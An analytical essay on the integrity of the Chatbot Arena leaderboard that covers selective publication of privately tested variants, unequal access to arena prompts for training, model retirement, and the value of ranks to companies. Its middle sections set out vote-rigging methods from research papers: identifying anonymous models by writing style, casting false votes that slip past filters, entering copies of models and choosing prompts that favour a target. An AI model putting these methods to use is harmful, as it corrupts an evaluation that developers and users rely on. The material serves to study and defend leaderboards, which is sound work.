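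In the spring of 2025, votes cast after a model's release came too late to correct the score that companies advertised on launch day. The operators published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so every vote behind the score could predate the release. If a company had tested 27 identical copies of a model and released the one that scored highest, a score based only on those earlier votes would have been about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes after the release would have halved the error.

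The operators said in their reply that they would mark such scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label in their later rules has no such threshold. The label is a warning to readers, but the lucky votes stay in the score.

### When the chosen variant suits the voters

The remaining 38 points reflect a real preference for this variant among visitors to Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, the operators wrote that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimise models for the preferences of millions of people. In another statement, quoted by The Logic, they said that testing shows which variant their community likes best and that this "doesn't mean the leaderboard is biased".

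Testing several versions in private can be reasonable. A company has to choose one to release, and it can choose better if it knows what people think of the candidates. Picking the favourite also benefits anyone who wants the chatbot that Chatbot Arena's visitors would enjoy most.

But most people use the score as a sign that the model is good in general. The extra 38 points may or may not support this, depending on why the variants differed. Suppose a variant's score is the sum of the quality of its content and the appeal of its style, and that the two vary independently. If style accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores, it will also account for three quarters of the lead on average. The company would then have gained about 28 points from a more appealing style and about ten from better content.

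These proportions are invented, and no published data show the real ones. But late in development, candidates often come from the same base model and differ mainly in their final tuning, which strongly affects length, layout and tone. Style could therefore matter more when comparing one company's variants than when comparing models from different companies. Style control would remove only some of this effect.

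Machine learning researchers normally choose between versions of a model on one set of examples and report the chosen version's performance on another. Chatbot Arena collects new votes for the final score, but they come from the same population, with the same tastes, as the votes used to choose the variant. More votes therefore can't show whether its advantage carries over to different people or tasks. To check that, someone would have to test both the chosen and rejected variants in those settings, which only the company can do while the rejected variants remain private.

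Publishing only the best variant also distorts comparisons between companies when one tests 27 variants and another tests one. If every company chose the best of ten equally varied variants, all their scores would rise by about the same amount and the order would hardly change. When the numbers are unequal, readers may draw the wrong conclusion about which company builds better models, even if the released models' scores are correct.

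### Whether every company had the same chance

Singh and colleagues accuse the operators of an "unstated policy" that let selected companies test many variants. The operators reply that the policy had been public for over a year. LMSYS (2024) did publish its procedure for anonymous tests in March 2024, and that procedure also let companies withdraw a model before it had collected enough votes.

The published policy described private testing of one model but did not mention that a company could test dozens of variants at once. The operators seem to have recognised this gap, because they promised in their reply to state explicitly that all companies may test multiple variants.

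On favouritism, the operators say that any company could submit as many variants as it liked, within the platform's capacity, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some companies knew about the option, because use was very unequal and no university took part. A lack of information could explain this, but so could universities having fewer models to test, and the evidence does not show that the operators turned anyone away.

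The operators also pointed out that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This comparison is a little unfair because Cohere's numbers partly result from the investigation itself. Singh and colleagues state that Cohere had never tested private variants before this period, and that it submitted the four variants they counted on the main leaderboard for their study of private testing.

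### Publishing the other scores

The operators' reply disappointed Willison because it didn't address the point that interested him most. He argued that if companies can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, they have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and readers lose useful information about how good the companies are at building models. He asked for a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants the company had tested and the other variants' scores.

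Such a footnote would help readers interpret a top score. Suppose a model leads with 1400 points and its company tested 20 others. If the others scored between 1385 and 1398, the company has a strong family of models and which one it chose hardly mattered. If they scored around 1340, the winner either was lucky or has something the others lack, and readers would want to know whether it is more accurate or just wordier. Statisticians could also use the number of variants and the spread of their scores to estimate how much of the lead was luck and subtract it.

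Cohere makes a similar proposal on its page about the study. It wants companies to disclose all their attempts, with no option to withdraw a score after submission. It also wants a public limit on the number of private variants, for example three per company at once.

A limit of three variants would reduce the expected lead in the earlier example from 42 points to 18. But if it applied only to variants tested at the same time, a company could test 27 in nine rounds of three. The paper's longer recommendation, a cap for each model launch, would prevent this, although the operators would need to decide which variants belong to which launch. Disclosure would be easier to enforce, since the operators already have all the scores. Companies might object to revealing unreleased work, but the operators could publish the scores after the launch without describing the variants.

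Arena has not adopted either proposal. Its April 2026 rules let every company test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints, and set no maximum. Each variant stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes, unless the company withdraws it earlier.

The same rules require at least one public model in every battle and reserve at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. Companies also receive visitors' prompts from these battles and can use them for training.

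Arena now explains in its *FAQ* that models with codenames are unreleased versions, that companies test different numbers of them, and that a version gets a public score if the company decides to release it and it meets the leaderboard's requirements. The rules do not require Arena or the company to disclose how many other versions the company tested.

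## Training on the leaderboard's own prompts

A company that enters a model on Chatbot Arena and serves it through its own API receives every prompt the platform sends to that model. With enough models in enough battles, the company collects a large sample of the prompts used to rank models and can train its next model on them.

Singh and colleagues argue that a few large companies receive most of this data, and that training on it raises scores without making models better in general. They have good evidence of unequal access, but their evidence for the effect on scores comes mainly from one small experiment.

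### What a company receives

The company sees each prompt and its own model's answer, but it has to learn from the leaderboard's operators which answer won. Under the rules that Singh and colleagues examined, a developer could request 20% of the data from its own models' battles. A developer whose model ran on someone else's servers often had only this sample and the public datasets.

Cohere logged 567,319 requests from Chatbot Arena through its interface, while the operators' sample for its models contained 43,729 battles. The figures cover different periods, and one battle can produce several requests, but the interface clearly provided more data.

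Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its public models had appeared in, which gave OpenAI 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The table shows the shares by type of licence. "Open-weight" here means models that anyone can download under a restrictive licence, and "open-source" means those with permissive licences. The last column divides each share by the number of models.

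| Type of model | Models | Estimated share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

An average proprietary model therefore received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one. The gap between Google's 19.2% and the 29.7% for all 83 open-weight models is much larger, partly because Google had many popular models.

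The shares understate how many of the prompts the largest companies saw. Each battle has two places, one for each model, and the shares count places. If the platform paired models at random, a company with 20.4% of the places would see the prompts from about 37% of the battles. The public counts also leave out private variants, through which companies receive more prompts.

The operators objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not 8.8%. But the 8.8% figure covers only open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

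### Why some models appear more often

Testing more variants brings more prompts. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The platform also shows some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues calculated each company's highest daily sampling rate, the percentage of a day's battles that included one of its models. The highest rate was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta. The startup Reka had the lowest maximum, at 3.3%.

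These figures are extremes from small samples. OpenAI's comes from 28 February 2025, when GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers' script recorded, so the margin of error is about plus or minus nine points. Reka's single model appeared in five of 151. With 60 models in rotation, each would appear in 3.3% of battles if all were treated equally, so Reka's rate does not necessarily mean that its model was penalised. New models get extra battles, so a company that frequently launches models has more chances to record a high rate. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, reached 13% on its busiest day in the sample, while Anthropic's ageing Claude 3 Opus never got above 2%.

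Still, the rates did not match the method that the operators had proposed in the platform's founding paper. For a pair of models with n votes and an estimated variance v in the results, the chance of being drawn would be proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

This is how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about the pair. If v is the same for both, a pair with 100 votes is drawn about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the platform used this rule.

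LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a website that depends on volunteers, but it also gives the maker of a high-ranking model more data for training the next one. The rules have since changed. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a public model's chance of selection rose with its score and with the uncertainty about that score. By April 2026, Arena described the chances as "typically uniform", with increases for new and leading models.

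The operators say uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, because the regression reweights the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's frequency. If one pair of models has 10,000 votes and another has 100, each vote on the second pair counts 100 times as much. This can correct the scores for unequal numbers of battles, but the companies behind the first pair still receive 10,000 prompts.

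Finally, a model stops collecting prompts when the operators retire it. The count of 205 silently retired models is too high, because Singh and colleagues included every public model that had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Their breakdown by licence implies that about 38 of these were among the 47 on the official list, so the operators had retired about 167 without listing them. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the open groups, so a larger share of proprietary models was still active.

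### How well old prompts predict new ones

Visitors keep writing new prompts, so nobody can memorise the whole test in advance, but some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month shrank each month's set by 20% on average. Of December's prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

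About ten in eleven prompts did not return, even in similar words, so knowing what visitors tend to ask about is probably more useful than knowing the exact questions. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Prompts in Russian grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A company that noticed this could add more Russian to its training data without copying any prompts. It could also have a language model write new examples that resemble the real prompts.

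### The fine-tuning experiment

To measure how much such data can help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family. They trained each copy on example answers and varied only the share that came from Chatbot Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each copy trained for about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, so arena data replaced other data rather than adding to the total.

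They then tested the three models on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Share of arena data | Arena examples, approximately | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 42.7% | 64.4% |
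| 70% | 116,000 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase is worth about 204 points. Three quarters of that gain came with the first 30% of arena data.

Training on arena examples greatly improved the model's results on questions from the same source, but its exam results fell slightly. The exam results showed no steady trend, since the model with the most arena data did better than the one with the middle amount. If the arena examples had improved the model's knowledge and reasoning in general, its exam results should have risen too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Chatbot Arena.

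That conclusion is plausible, but MMLU is a poor test of it because its questions differ from Arena-Hard's in format as well as source. Training on conversations could teach a model to explain things clearly to anyone, which would hardly affect its score on a multiple-choice exam. A fairer comparison would use open-ended questions from people who had never visited Chatbot Arena.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses a design that would separate these possibilities. It describes training a model on copies or paraphrases of half the questions in a benchmark, then testing it on the originals, the other half, and a related benchmark. Gains that extend to the other half but not to the related benchmark count as "shallow generalization". Researchers could do the same with arena prompts and similar requests from another chat service.

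A training example needs an answer as well as a prompt, but Singh and colleagues describe the arena data only as samples from battles, which leaves the source of the answers unclear. If those answers came from stronger or wordier models than the answers in Cohere's collection, the model may have gained by imitating them, regardless of the prompts. GPT-4o might then have favored its responses for their extra length.

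### What the operators dispute

LMArena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes, and therefore did not support any claim about Chatbot Arena. LMArena is right that nobody has shown a gain of 112%, or of 204 points, on the live leaderboard. But Arena-Hard is meant to predict that leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two. It is unclear whether the prediction still holds for a model trained on arena data. Entering all three models on Chatbot Arena and comparing their scores would show whether it does.

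Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, since they didn't tune the training and some companies may have five to ten times as much arena data. But the result could also overstate the advantage in practice. Few large companies start without human preference data, since they have other sources of it, and the second increase in arena data helped much less than the first. The experiment also doesn't show what any company did with its prompts. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use them, but they infer this from the value of a high rank.

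Using the data would not have broken the rules. The operators say they share conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies "to help them improve their models". In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) calls this training on the test task, which can be a legitimate way to make a model that people like, and distinguishes it from training on the test set, which is cheating. He considers training on the test task unfair only when some developers can do much more of it than others.

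### Who gets the data now

Dominguez-Olmedo proposes releasing all the arena data so that every developer can train on it. He argues that a cap on future collection would let companies keep the data they already have, and that once everyone has a very large dataset, more preference data adds little.

In 2024, LMSYS said it shared only 20% of its data with the public to reduce the risk of overfitting. This limit restricted outsiders much more than companies that received the prompts directly through their interfaces. A full release would narrow the gap, though these companies would still see new prompts first. It would also expose visitors' conversations, and Arena cites privacy as one reason for not publishing full logs.

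Equal access to the prompts would make the competition fairer, but it would not make the scores more informative about other uses. If every company trained on the same prompts, their models might all score higher on Chatbot Arena without improving elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this. A high rank would mean that the site's visitors like the model, and readers would have to decide how much that matters to them.

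LMArena has released part of its data. In mid-2025, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, with model names, so that others could reproduce the ranking. It said only that it might release some of the prompts and answers. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that the latest public release with conversations has 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. That is about 1.5% of the votes the leaderboard had collected by November 2026, and the prompts are more than a year old.

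Companies still get more, because the April 2026 rules continue to let Arena share conversations from private tests with them. Arena first removes personal details with automatic tools. It also mentions this sharing with model developers in its FAQ.

### How retirement can distort the scores

Retiring a model also affects the ranking, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that all votes come from the same kind of contest. Suppose model B beats model D in 90% of battles on the prompts visitors submit this year, but in only 20% on next year's prompts. If both models stay and play equally often each year, B wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. If the operators retire D after the first year, the two models have only that year's battles between them, and those battles alone put B 382 points ahead.

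Singh and colleagues took these two win rates from a simulation with four models and 2,000 battles. Removing D halfway through changed the order of the whole table, placing A and D too low and B and C too high. Reweighting by pair cannot fix this because it corrects for how often two models were compared, not for which prompts were used.

The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but its win rates are invented and the reversal between B and D is extreme. Singh and colleagues did not measure how much the win rates between real models changed as the prompts changed.

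In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues restricted which of seven models could be compared with each other, and found that the fit put four of them in the wrong order. The fit has a unique, finite solution only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If one group always won, the best estimate of its lead would be infinite.

They warn that retirements could break up the real leaderboard in the same way. This seems unlikely as long as the operators keep the old votes, because a retired model stays linked to every model it has played, and a new model joins the network by playing any model already in it. A complete break would require replacing all the active models at once. A more realistic worry is that the comparison between two generations of models may depend on a few hundred old votes.

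In response to the criticism, the operators began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025. Their rules for retirement are still loose. The April 2026 version allows it when a newer model in the same series exists, or when "multiple" companies offer cheaper and strictly better models, but doesn't define "series" or "multiple". Singh and colleagues propose instead retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each category (proprietary, open-weight and open-source), so that no category disappears faster than the others.

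## Manipulating votes, prompts and the list of competitors

A model's rank depends on who votes, what they ask and which competitors are on the list. The operators change that list whenever they retire a model. Someone who wanted to raise a model's rank could deliberately change any of the three without changing the model itself.

### How few votes hold up a ranking

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They used a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. There were too many combinations to test them all, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check the result. Deleting two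 votes was enough to change the top-ranked model.

Both votes were defeats for GPT-4-0125-preview, one of two versions of GPT-4 at the top. In one battle, a visitor had asked how to write Python classes that people can install with pip, and preferred an answer from the much weaker Vicuna-13B that broke off early. In the other, a student wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV and chose the general AI projects suggested by a model ranked 45th. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, rated GPT-4's answers as clearly better in both cases. Without these two defeats, GPT-4-0125-preview moved ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of them led at first, but deleting a model's defeats should raise its score, so this must be the order.)

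Such votes matter because the Bradley-Terry fit responds most strongly to surprises. Each vote pulls on a model's score with a force of

y − p

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the chance of winning that the current scores predict. If the leader has a 95% chance against a weak opponent, a win pulls its score up with a force of 0.05 and a loss pulls it down with a force of 0.95. The leader needs 19 such wins to make up for one such loss. A loss to an equally strong model has a force of only 0.5.

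Even a surprising loss changes the score very little. Deleting a loss raises a model's score by roughly p, its predicted chance of winning that battle, divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all its battles, times 174 Arena points. If a model has 5,000 battles and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, deleting one loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning adds 0.95/1,000 × 174, or 0.17 points, and deleting two adds a third of a point. These inputs are invented, but the two versions of GPT-4 must have been extremely close for two votes to reverse their order. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the leaders were practically tied, and provides very little evidence about whether a few odd votes could lift a bad model to the top.

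Other results in the study support this reading. Huang, Shen and colleagues removed the runner-up from the data, which gave the leader a larger margin, and then had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the models ranked second to fifth, they had to delete 63 votes.

MT-Bench was much more robust. Putting Claude-v1 above GPT-4 required deleting 92 of the 3,355 human comparisons on its questions, or 2.74%. The researchers think this is probably because MT-Bench has expert raters and carefully written questions. That may have helped, but the set also has only six models, and a wide gap between the first two would have the same effect. Careless judging can't explain the researchers' basketball result, in which removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

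In the operators' official ranking, models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place, but deleting 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. These results are all worst cases, because the deleted votes were picked for their effect. When the researchers instead deleted 1% of the votes (about 575) at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 votes, they changed the leader with three reversals, five deletions or nine additions. They also tried a stricter test, which requires the challenger's whole confidence interval to end up above that of the model it overtakes. Meeting this requirement took 13 times as many vote changes on average. The stricter test is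 more relevant for readers who already treat overlapping intervals as ties.

### Adding false votes

An outsider can add votes to the operators' database but can't delete existing ones. Two papers at ICML 2025 estimated how many added votes it would take to change the rankings.

The attacker first has to work out which models are behind the labels A and B. Blind voting makes this difficult for a person, but software can learn to recognise models' writing habits. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. On answers from three models obtained through Chatbot Arena, it identified between 22 and 30 out of 30 correctly, depending on the model and the prompts. Fleisig and colleagues' most confident guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight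 models, but 40–50% of the time for OpenAI's models. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who votes for one model whenever it appears. On a simulated leaderboard, the model llama-13b started in 129th place with 2,443 votes. Moving it up one place took 126 false votes, and moving it up 50 took 1,246. If the attacker recognised models with only 90% accuracy, moving it up 50 places took 1,383.

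These figures count only the battles in which the attacker believes the target is present. Min and colleagues note that with more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in about 1% of battles. At that rate, the attacker would need about 12,600 battles to cast 126 useful votes, and about 125,000 to cast 1,246. A daily limit on votes from each IP address would make this very slow.

Min and colleagues designed an attack that votes in every battle, not just those that include the target model. The leaderboard's regression links all the scores, so a vote between two other models can lower a rival of the target or raise a model that the target usually beats. In a simulation with 1.7 million stored votes, a model in 92nd place rose five places with 5,000 false votes and 22 places with 50,000. When the attacker went through the same numbers of battles but voted only in the target's own,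 the model rose one place and 13 places, respectively. Even when the target never appeared in a battle, 20,000 votes on other models raised it five or six places.

According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking. This is plausible for a gain of one place where scores are close, but larger gains take thousands of votes.

### Logins, filters and their limits

Min and colleagues told the operators about the threat in September 2024 and tested three defences on their simulation.

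The simplest defense was to suspend anyone who gives the same verdict too many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 identical verdicts, this removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who skips every battle without the target model. An attacker can avoid suspension by varying the verdicts.

The second defense was a statistical test that compares a user's votes with the normal pattern. At first, it caught the main version of the new attack. But when the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look ordinary, the detection rate dropped to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

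The third defence discards votes that contradict the existing scores. In the version tested, the filter ignores a new vote if the loser had a predicted chance of winning above 70%. The attack still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. The filter would also distort a leaderboard that nobody was attacking. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards every new vote for the weaker model and keeps every new vote for the stronger one, so the stronger model appears to win every time.

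Making false votes harder to cast is more promising. Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed logins, vote limits and detection of malicious users. Three of them, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, also worked on Chatbot Arena's founding paper. The group considers the attack feasible to prevent and said it was working with the operators, who were then adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. The filter for anomalous voting patterns followed in September 2025. These measures should help against a single person with a script, but a large group of people who each cast a few false votes is much harder to catch.

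### The Borda count and the copy effect

Some attacks work without false votes. Fleisig and colleagues build on the link between the Bradley-Terry model and the Borda count. In a Borda count, each extra candidate that a voter ranks between two rivals widens the gap between them by one point.

The Bradley-Terry model can behave in the same way. If every pair of models has had the same number of battles, it ranks the models by total wins. Suppose models A, B and C have had 100 battles per pair. Somebody then enters an exact copy of C, which gets the same results as C against A and B and splits its battles with C evenly.

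| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Wins against the copy | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 46 | 80 | 126 | 80 | 206 |
| B | 54 | – | 75 | 129 | 75 | 204 |
| C | 20 | 25 | – | 45 | 50 | 95 |

B leads at first, with three more wins than A. After the copy is added, A has two more wins than B. The fitted scores also reverse, from a lead of about eight points for B to a lead of about four for A. Nobody has changed a vote, and B still wins most of its battles against A.

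The copy of C helps A because A does unusually well against C. B beats A 54% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that B will beat C 82% of the time, but B wins only 75%. Each copy of C gives this shortfall more weight. If B had beaten C 82% of the time, the copy would have made no difference, so the attack works only where real results differ from the formula's predictions.

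Political scientists call this tactic strategic nomination. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documented both strategic nomination and strategic voting in Kiribati, a Pacific country that uses the Borda count in some elections.

In the third attack, strategic prompting, the attacker chooses questions that favor a particular model. Someone who wants to promote a model that is good at Hungarian can ask all their questions in Hungarian and vote honestly. They don't have to identify any models, and a filter for dishonest votes won't detect them.

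### Results on 55 models

Fleisig and colleagues tested the attacks on about 100,000 stored votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 55 models. For strategic voting, they compared a slow method, which recalculates the scores to choose each vote, with the simple rule of voting for the target if it is present and otherwise for the weaker model.

| Attack | Limit | Largest rise | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
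| False votes, slow method | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than ten places |
| False votes, simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 15 models reached the top five |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | Most rises were between one and seven places |
| Prompts in one language | 10,000 battles | 15 places | Ranks began to move with as few as 500 |
| Copies and prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places | Nine models rose more than ten places |

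The rise of 45 places is unusual, since only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combined attack. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were easiest to move up, because a small gain in points takes them past several competitors. An attacker could raise a model two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes.

The results for copies and prompts are probably too high because the experiment reuses old battles. Each added copy of a model received all of the original's battles, so if model A had been lucky against C, ten copies repeated that luck ten times. Real copies would be judged in new battles. Ten copies of an average model also add about 36,000 battles to a set of 100,000, and on a real platform visitors would have to supply them.

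The same problem is worse for prompts. The researchers chose the language in which each model ranked highest, accepting languages with as few as 20 battles. They then repeated battles from that language up to 10,000 times in total. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place with Hungarian prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. With so few battles, a handful of lucky wins can make a model look strong in a language. The rises tended to be larger when a model's best language had fewer battles, as one would expect if luck explained part of them. However, sorting prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics gave rises of up to 14 places, so languages with few battles are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

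The main results also assume that the attacker can identify the models, although the researchers found this unreliable for OpenAI's models. The test data consists of votes on models from 2024 and earlier, and the main leaderboard is now far larger. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their data from a quarter of the original to double, the attacks needed roughly the same percentage of votes. If that still holds for the 9.2 million votes of November 2026, an attack equivalent to their 10,000 votes would need more than 900,000. Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the test data.

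The total is a poor guide to how secure the top places are, though, because new models have few votes of their own. In late November 2026, the leading model had 4,255 votes and was seven points ahead. If it won about half of its battles, roughly 90 false losses would cancel that lead. An attacker would still have to find the model's battles and get past the filters. The confidence intervals of the first two models already overlapped, but a company that wants to advertise first place may care more about the order than about the intervals.

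Fleisig and colleagues also mention concurrent work, presented at ICML in 2026, in which Chris Hays and colleagues find that a company can benefit from entering copies of its own model. Several copies would at least give the company several chances at a lucky score, as private variants do.

### Protecting the list and the prompts

Operators can make strategic nomination harder by refusing to list many similar models at once. Chatbot Arena's October 2026 rules cover companies' own models, so an outsider probably could not enter ten copies of someone else's model. A company could still enter several near-identical versions of one of its own weak models.

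Fleisig and colleagues also propose a change to the scoring, based on the variant of the Borda count used in Nauru, where researchers found the same tactics much less effective. They first rank the models by their head-to-head results and then multiply the wins of the model at rank r by

w = (1 − β) + β/r

All wins count equally when β = 0. With β = 0.75, the setting they preferred, the largest rise due to copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average model's best possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

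This protection against copies has a serious drawback, because it exaggerates the lead of whichever model is already ahead. At β = 0.75, each of the leader's wins counts as one, while each of the tenth-ranked model's wins counts as 0.325. If the two models split their battles evenly, the regression would treat the leader as having won 75% of them.

One proposed defence against strategic prompting is to group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions can't dominate the score. But equal weights would give a language with 20 battles as much influence as English, and an attacker could concentrate on the smallest groups. Weighting each language by its usual share of visitors would avoid this, although the operators would have to update the shares as the audience changed.

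### Evidence from live leaderboards

The studies of rigged votes show what an attacker might achieve against a site with no working defences, but they do not document a real fraud. Min et al. and Huang, Nasr et al. used simulated leaderboards, and Fleisig et al. chose not to manipulate live rankings for ethical reasons.

Automated voting was possible in early 2025, since Singh and colleagues used a script to look for private variants. The operators' filter discarded the script's votes, but an attacker would try to make every vote look ordinary. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because they can't see which accounts or addresses the votes come from. The operators can see this, and they could publish how many votes their filters reject and which models those votes favoured.

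The list of competitors affects real rankings even without fraud. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the stored votes and compared the order of the remaining models before and after. Some moved by up to four places. Removing the Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had been in more battles than any other model. Removing the same number of battles at random explained some of these shifts but not all.

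## What a high rank is worth to companies and researchers

Nobody would test dozens of variants or cast thousands of false votes if a high rank brought no reward. Companies use ranks to promote their models, and academics use win rates to show that a new training method works. Both uses are easy to document, but it is much harder to find out how much a better rank earns anyone.

### Ranks in product launches

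Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro at a company event in May 2025 as first in every category on LMArena. ZDNet Korea describes this as a leading example in a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, who argues that companies now stress such rankings more than technical performance. Meta had advertised Llama 4 in April 2025 with its score of 1417. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited their ranks in launch announcements, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

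According to ZDNet Korea's summary, Hind complains that small changes in the rankings look like real progress, so developers concentrate on narrowly beating the leader instead of making something more useful. The gaps between models lend some support to the first part of his complaint. In late November 2026, Google's leading model was statistically tied with Meta's, but only Google could advertise first place. It is harder to show that any developer neglected useful work to reach the top.

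### Whether users follow the ranking

The best available data on users come from Raman, Fang and Chen's *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which compares Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. Between January 2025 and September 2026, models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of OpenRouter's tokens. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could match only 213 of OpenRouter's 408 models to the leaderboard and counted the rest as outside this range.

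But 150 points is a wide range. In late November 2026, the model in fifteenth place was only 34 points behind the leader. The 70% figure shows that people mostly use strong models, but it isn't evidence that moving from fifth place to first attracts customers. A good model would get more votes and more traffic even if no customer looked at the leaderboard. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier research that found a correlation between rank and commercial adoption, but model quality could also explain that correlation.

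Usage has also become more evenly spread. Raman and colleagues measure this with an "effective number" of developers,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one developer's share of the tokens. Four developers with equal shares give a value of 4. If one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the value is about 1.4. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose by a factor of 2.7. If most customers simply chose whichever model was first, usage should have stayed more concentrated.

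A better test would compare models only a few points apart, because chance largely decides which of them tops the list. If the one on top got extra traffic, its rank would probably be the cause. The same comparison could test the claim in TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* that the leaderboard influences "funding, launches, and PR cycles". The influence on launches is obvious, and an influence on funding is plausible because many investors can't judge a model themselves.

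### Why papers on preference tuning report win rates

For academics, the reward is a result they can publish. For example, *SimPO* (2024), by Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, introduced a simpler alternative to direct preference optimization, one of the methods Meta used for Llama 4. SimPO trains a model to give the preferred answer a higher average probability per token than the rejected one, by at least a set margin.

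Meng and colleagues tested their method on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. They reported that it beat direct preference optimization by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Their best model, built on a Google model with nine billion parameters, had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model that October. So an academic group with a small open model could report a higher win rate than the leading commercial systems. On Chatbot Arena, the same model came first only among models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

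A gain of 6.4 points is also less impressive because Dubois and colleagues had raised Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate by five points just by asking it for more detail, with no training. This comparison doesn't show whether such gains reflect better alignment.

These tests are attractive partly because they are cheap. Suppose a paper compares eight tuning methods on four starting models, for a total of 32 models. Scoring them all on AlpacaEval takes 25,760 verdicts, which an LLM judge can supply quickly. Collecting 3,000 human votes per model would mean 96,000 votes in total. Experts are even harder to find. According to ZDNet Korea, Chatbot Arena co-founder Ion Stoica recalled that almost all the experts his team asked to evaluate answers had said they were too busy.

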